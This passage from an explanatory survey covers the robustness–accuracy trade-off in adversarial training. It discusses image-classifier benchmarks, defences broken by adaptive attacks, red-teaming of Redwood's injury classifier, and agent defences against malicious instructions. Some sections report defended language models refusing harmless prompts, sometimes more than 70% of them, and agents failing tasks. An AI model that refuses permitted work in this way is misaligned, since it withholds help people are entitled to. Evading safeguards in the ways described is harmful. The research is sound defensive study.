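*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which standard and robust accuracy conflict no matter how much data the learner has. Each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each case also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

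With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A learner trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

If the adversary can shift every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η, it can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then gives the right label only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

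No other classifier can combine the best of both. Consider an attacked case with label +1 whose strong feature is also +1. Its weak features now follow the distribution for label −1, so the whole case looks like an unattacked case with label −1 and a misleading strong feature. A classifier that labels the attacked case correctly must get its unattacked double wrong. Attacked cases of this kind make up 95% of the total and their unattacked doubles only 5%, so each point of clean accuracy given up can buy at most 19 points of attacked accuracy. In general,

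$$\text{attacked accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error}$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% attacked accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A better design cannot remove this constraint, as with the sensitivity integral in robust control. Protection is still worthwhile here, since it lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points and raises attacked accuracy by 94.9 points. By the formula C / (C + L), the strong feature alone is better once the adversary alters more than about 5% of cases.

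Real images seem to contain weak features of this sort. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training of a linear classifier gave weight even to features with little relation to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the features more strongly related to the label also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weaker ones back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

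Tsipras and colleagues also argued that robust networks rely on features that match human perception, but later evidence limits that claim. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared people's judgments with those of 17 of the most robust image classifiers on a public leaderboard. The classifiers agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, while the highest agreement possible, given how much people differ from one another, was about 86% to 88%. The more robust classifiers were no closer to people than the less robust ones.

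### Tasks with no necessary cost

The conflict disappears if the strong feature is always right, because a classifier that uses only that feature makes no mistakes with or without an attack. Some tasks with imperfect features have no conflict either. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and a single feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label. The best boundary is at 0. An adversary who can shift the feature by 0.5 brings the two groups closer together, but by symmetry the best boundary stays at 0. The attack lowers accuracy from 84% to 69%, but robustness doesn't lower clean accuracy, because the robust classifier and the ordinary one are the same.

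If 80% of cases have the label −1, the best boundary against an adversary with limit ε is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{2(1-\epsilon)}$$

Without an adversary, the boundary is at 0.69 and clean accuracy is 88.79%. Setting the adversary's limit ε to 0.1 moves the boundary to 0.77 and lowers clean accuracy to 88.75%. Setting ε to 0.5 moves the boundary to 1.39 and lowers clean accuracy to 86.3%. The first small increase in ε barely lowers clean accuracy because accuracy, like the nominal cost in robust control, is flat at its optimum.

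Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that for classifiers that can take any shape, the distance between the robust boundary and the ordinary one grows at most in proportion to ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. They contrast this with the severe conflict between accuracy and robustness that Preetum Nakkiran and others found in linear classifiers. Nakkiran's explanation was that such classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust.

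The theorem does not contradict the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because the adversary's limit in that example is not small. It equals the distance between the two labels' means on every weak feature. The theorem also limits only how far the boundary moves, not how many more mistakes the classifier makes. With finite data, the proof requires between about $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ and $\epsilon^{-3d}$ examples, where d is the number of features. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ examples, and even a small photograph has thousands of features, one for each pixel value.

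In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also gives up no performance against an opponent who plays an equilibrium policy. No policy can earn more than the value of the game against that opponent, and an equilibrium policy guarantees that value. In the left-right game, the guarded mixture earns less than A against the ordinary opponent only because that opponent goes left too often, a mistake that A exploits. If the ordinary opponents already play well, robustness should therefore reduce performance against them only slightly.

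### Too little data or too small a model

A learner may be unable to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even when one exists. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can require much more labeled data than ordinary learning, even in simple problems. It may also require a larger network, because a robust classifier has to be right throughout a neighborhood of each image, which may take a more complicated decision boundary.

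The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, because the altered images served as extra examples. The benefit shrank as they added data, and with enough data adversarial training gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training.

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One large network design appears twice on its late-2020 leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Extra training images raised the network's clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and its accuracy under attack from 57.14% to 65.87%. An ordinarily trained network had 94.78% clean accuracy and classified no attacked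 images correctly.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 defended networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table lists the most robust network on each task. The last column gives the average loss in clean accuracy across all defended networks for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

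| Task and adversary's limit | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Best ordinary network, clean | Average loss against same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

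The "total change" is the Euclidean length of the change to all the pixels together, and Bunzel treats it as a weaker attack, which fits its lower cost. (Bunzel also gives a larger average loss for CIFAR-100, 17.5 points, that includes approximate matches. At least one of those matches appears to be wrong, since it compares a CIFAR-100 network with a reference accuracy of 95.34%, the figure for CIFAR-10.)

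If ordinary networks misclassify every image the adversary alters, the best defended CIFAR-10 network is preferable to the best ordinary one when the adversary alters more than about 7% of images. For ImageNet the threshold is about 16%. The gap in clean accuracy on ImageNet narrowed between 2019 and 2024, as the average for defended networks rose from 62.6% to 77.4% and the best ordinary network rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. The newest network on the benchmark dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what current methods can do.

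Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far more data and larger networks could take CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss, a mixture of clean and attacked performance, with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

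where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and the other letters are fitted constants. They found that N and D should grow at roughly the same rate when the generated images are good. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited network.

Their best network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack, the latter about 3 points above the previous record. But the fitted curve flattens out near 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, a 2024 study of networks with certified protection, likewise found that each doubling of the data helps less, and that the benefit of generated images eventually fades unless the network also grows.

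The latest scaling study, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), reanalyzed public data on text classifiers built from the Pythia family of language models. The adversarial training compute needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training, while the compute for its initial training grows at least tenfold, so adversarial training takes a smaller share of total compute as models grow.

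That result is for a fixed attack, but attackers can also use more resources. Canale notes that in the study that supplied the data, attacks scaled faster than adversarial training. Canale wrote the preprint alone and makes no claim about current leading models. The training recipe also varied with model size.

Some other evidence that larger models are more robust is limited. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average success rate of attacks on image models by about 13 points. The attacks were random changes, masks and common image corruptions, none of them tailored to the model, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to an adaptive adversary. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared several defences in a simplified mathematical model, allowing each the same loss of ordinary performance. Extra capacity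 lowered the risk under attack more than adversarial training, stronger regularization or more varied data did, though a larger model also costs more to run.

### Oversized uncertainty sets and poor training

Part of the 10% of CIFAR-10 that scaling cannot get right comes from the uncertainty set. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 altered test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify those images. By the team's criteria, 727 of them no longer showed the object in the original label. Some were unrecognizable, and for 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

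When Bartoldson and colleagues removed attacked images that no longer looked like their original class to human judges, the same network's accuracy under attack rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact share of such images is uncertain because there were few judges and they worked on the project. Preliminary tests suggested that attacks during training can also produce such images. Training a network to call a picture of a deer a horse because the picture started as a horse teaches it something false, which may lower its accuracy on clean images. The remedy is to restrict attacks to changes that leave the right answer intact.

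Better training can reduce the drop in ordinary performance without new data or a different uncertainty set. TRADES (2019) adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on how much the predicted probabilities change under attack, and the designer sets the penalty's weight to choose how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists further improvements, including careful tuning, stronger variation of the training images and training that also perturbs the network's weights. Stopping early can also help, because long adversarial training can keep improving the score under attack on training images while that score falls on new ones.

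The late-2020 leaderboard shows what method alone can change. Three of its networks share one design and used no extra data:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Learnable boundary guidance (2020) | 88.22% | 52.86% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation (2020) | 85.36% | 56.17% |

Learnable boundary guidance improved on the 2018 method by both measures, although its designers used a slightly smaller limit, 7.9/255. The 2018 network had therefore lost some clean accuracy unnecessarily. Adversarial weight perturbation gave more protection but lower clean accuracy, so a trade-off remained among the better methods. Some networks were also poorly sized for their training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, to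 train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and gained about 1 point of attacked accuracy.

### Defences that only looked cheap

The measured loss in ordinary performance means little if the defence does not work. Many early defences of image classifiers were reported to have high accuracy under attack with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but most of these results came from weak tests. The usual attacks follow the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest. A defence can make the gradient zero, random or misleading, for example by rounding pixel values. The attack then stalls, but altered images that fool the classifier still exist.

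In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They designed attacks for each of the seven, defeating six completely and one in part. Adversarial training did not depend on the effect, which is one reason later work built on it.

Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied 13 defences tested this way and defeated them all. The designers had often adapted their attacks only superficially. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated, because each defence needs its own carefully tuned attack.

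AutoAttack gives up some thoroughness for convenience, but it exposed failed defences without being tailored to them. Four published defences on the 2020 leaderboard had clean accuracy between 89% and 94%, close to the ordinary network's 94.78%, but they lost so little because they gained almost no robustness: their accuracy under attack was between 0% and 1.35%. RobustBench calls adaptive evaluation valuable but too slow to standardize, so it restricts which kinds of defence it accepts. Its scores, like those of the fresh-adversary test, are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

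### Adversarial training of language models

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran an early test of adversarial training against rare failures in language models (*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, 2022). One model wrote continuations of stories, and a classifier rejected those in which someone got hurt. Using software that suggested changes, people searched for continuations with injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained the classifier on what they found.

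The researchers could make the classifier very strict with little effect on the quality of the accepted text, probably because a story has many harmless continuations and the writer could try again. The training doubled the time that contractors using the software needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes. Redwood Research had hoped for a system that never described an injury, as far as anyone could tell, but fell well short. Some failures were not caused by deception, since a classifier of limited ability could fail to understand that a scene involved an injury. A larger model would probably have made fewer of these mistakes.

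Adaptive attackers have since defeated many published defences of language models. Recent studies also find that the defences can reduce ordinary performance much more than Redwood's filter did, particularly for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) compared agents before and after training to resist malicious instructions. Undefended agents completed 50.5% to 86.6% of their tasks, and defended ones 1.0% to 80.4%. On the first step, 97% to 98% of the undefended agents' actions were valid, compared with 23% to 54% for the defended ones.

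The defended models also refused more harmless technical documents, and they were worse than the undefended ones at recognizing attacks. Since the training made the models worse at both, the extra refusals cannot have been a necessary trade-off. The study attributes the problem to shortcuts, meaning that the models reacted to certain keywords rather than to the actual request.

Making a model more robust often makes it refuse more harmless prompts. In *CHASE* (2026), a model trained against a learned attacker answered more than 60% of harmless factual questions but refused more than 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language or were set in a game or story. *Constitutional Adapters* (2026), which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs and involves no adversarial training, had a milder effect. Its interventions raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 percentage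 points. They hardly changed scores in general knowledge and mathematics but lowered scores in coding and tool use.

### Minimax regret

When some cost is unavoidable, the designer can still choose a less cautious objective than the worst case. Regret measures how much a policy loses compared with the best policy for the case that occurs. With $J(\pi, P)$ for the average return of policy π in case P, as before, the regret and the policy that minimizes its largest value are

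$$R(\pi, P) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', P) - J(\pi, P), \qquad \pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

In the left-right game, the best payoff is 10 if the opponent goes left and 5 if the opponent goes right. A policy that plays A with probability p therefore has a regret of 6 − 6p in the first case and 5p in the second. The two are equal at p = 6/11, where both are 30/11, or about 2.73. The guarded mixture has a regret of 5.45 if the opponent goes left. A designer who cannot randomize would choose A under minimax regret, since its largest regret is 5 and B's is 6, but would choose B under the worst-case rule.

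The minimax-regret mixture earns 6.77 against the ordinary opponent and 2.27 against one who always goes right. If the designer knew the chance q of meeting an adapting opponent, the better of A and the guarded mixture would do at least as well. A designer who doesn't know q could fall as much as 4.55 short of that better choice by playing A, or 4.45 short by playing the guarded mixture, but at most 2.27 short by playing the minimax-regret mixture.

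Regret is also useful for generating training environments. If an adversary designs mazes for a robot and gets a higher reward when the robot fails, it will soon build mazes with no way out, and the robot will learn nothing from them. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a second robot alongside the first. The adversary's reward is the second robot's return minus the first's, which estimates the first robot's regret. Both robots get zero return in an impossible maze, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. It does best with mazes that the second robot can solve and the first cannot yet, and these become harder as the first robot improves.

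In experiments, robots trained this way did better in complicated new mazes than robots trained on random mazes or against an adversary rewarded only for making them fail. The method depends on the second robot, however. If neither robot can solve a maze that has a solution, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building it.

### Robust satisficing

Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed another objective, robust satisficing. A worst-case designer has to decide how large the uncertainty set should be, which is often hard to judge. Their planner instead sets a target τ, a result somewhat below the best possible nominal one, and looks for the policy whose result falls below the target as slowly as possible when the model is wrong. Write $\hat{P}$ for the assumed distribution and Δ for a distance between distributions. The policy minimizes the number k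 for which

$$J(\pi, Q) \ge \tau - k \, \Delta(Q, \hat{P}) \quad \text{for every distribution } Q$$

The guarantee weakens gradually as the true distribution moves away from the assumed one, instead of ending at the edge of a set. The H∞ bound likewise covers disturbances of any size, and the damage it allows grows with their size.

In the left-right game, the opponent has a 10% chance of going right under the model. A policy that plays A with probability p has an expected payoff of 4.1 + 4.9p under the model, and this payoff falls by k = 11p − 1 per unit increase in the chance of going right. The least fragile policy that reaches a target of 8 has p = 0.80 and k = 7.76, so its payoff falls by 0.78 if that chance rises by ten percentage points.

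| Policy | Chance of playing A | Payoff against ordinary opponent | Payoff if opponent always goes right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 9.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Robust satisficing, target 8 | 80% | 8.00 | 1.02 | 3.98 |
| Minimax regret | 55% | 6.77 | 2.27 | 2.73 |
| Guarded mixture | 9% | 4.55 | 4.55 | 5.45 |

A target of 9 gives policy A, and a target of 50/11 gives the guarded mixture, with k = 0. The planner chooses a point between the two by setting an acceptable nominal payoff, without estimating how far the opponent may stray. When play is repeated, choosing between A and B based on their past results can do better than any of these fixed compromises.

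Robust satisficing suits problems where small errors are more likely than large ones, such as when a forecast is slightly off. An opponent who knows the policy has no reason to stay near the forecast and will go right every time. The policy with a target of 8 then earns 1.02, less than a quarter of what the guarded mixture guarantees.
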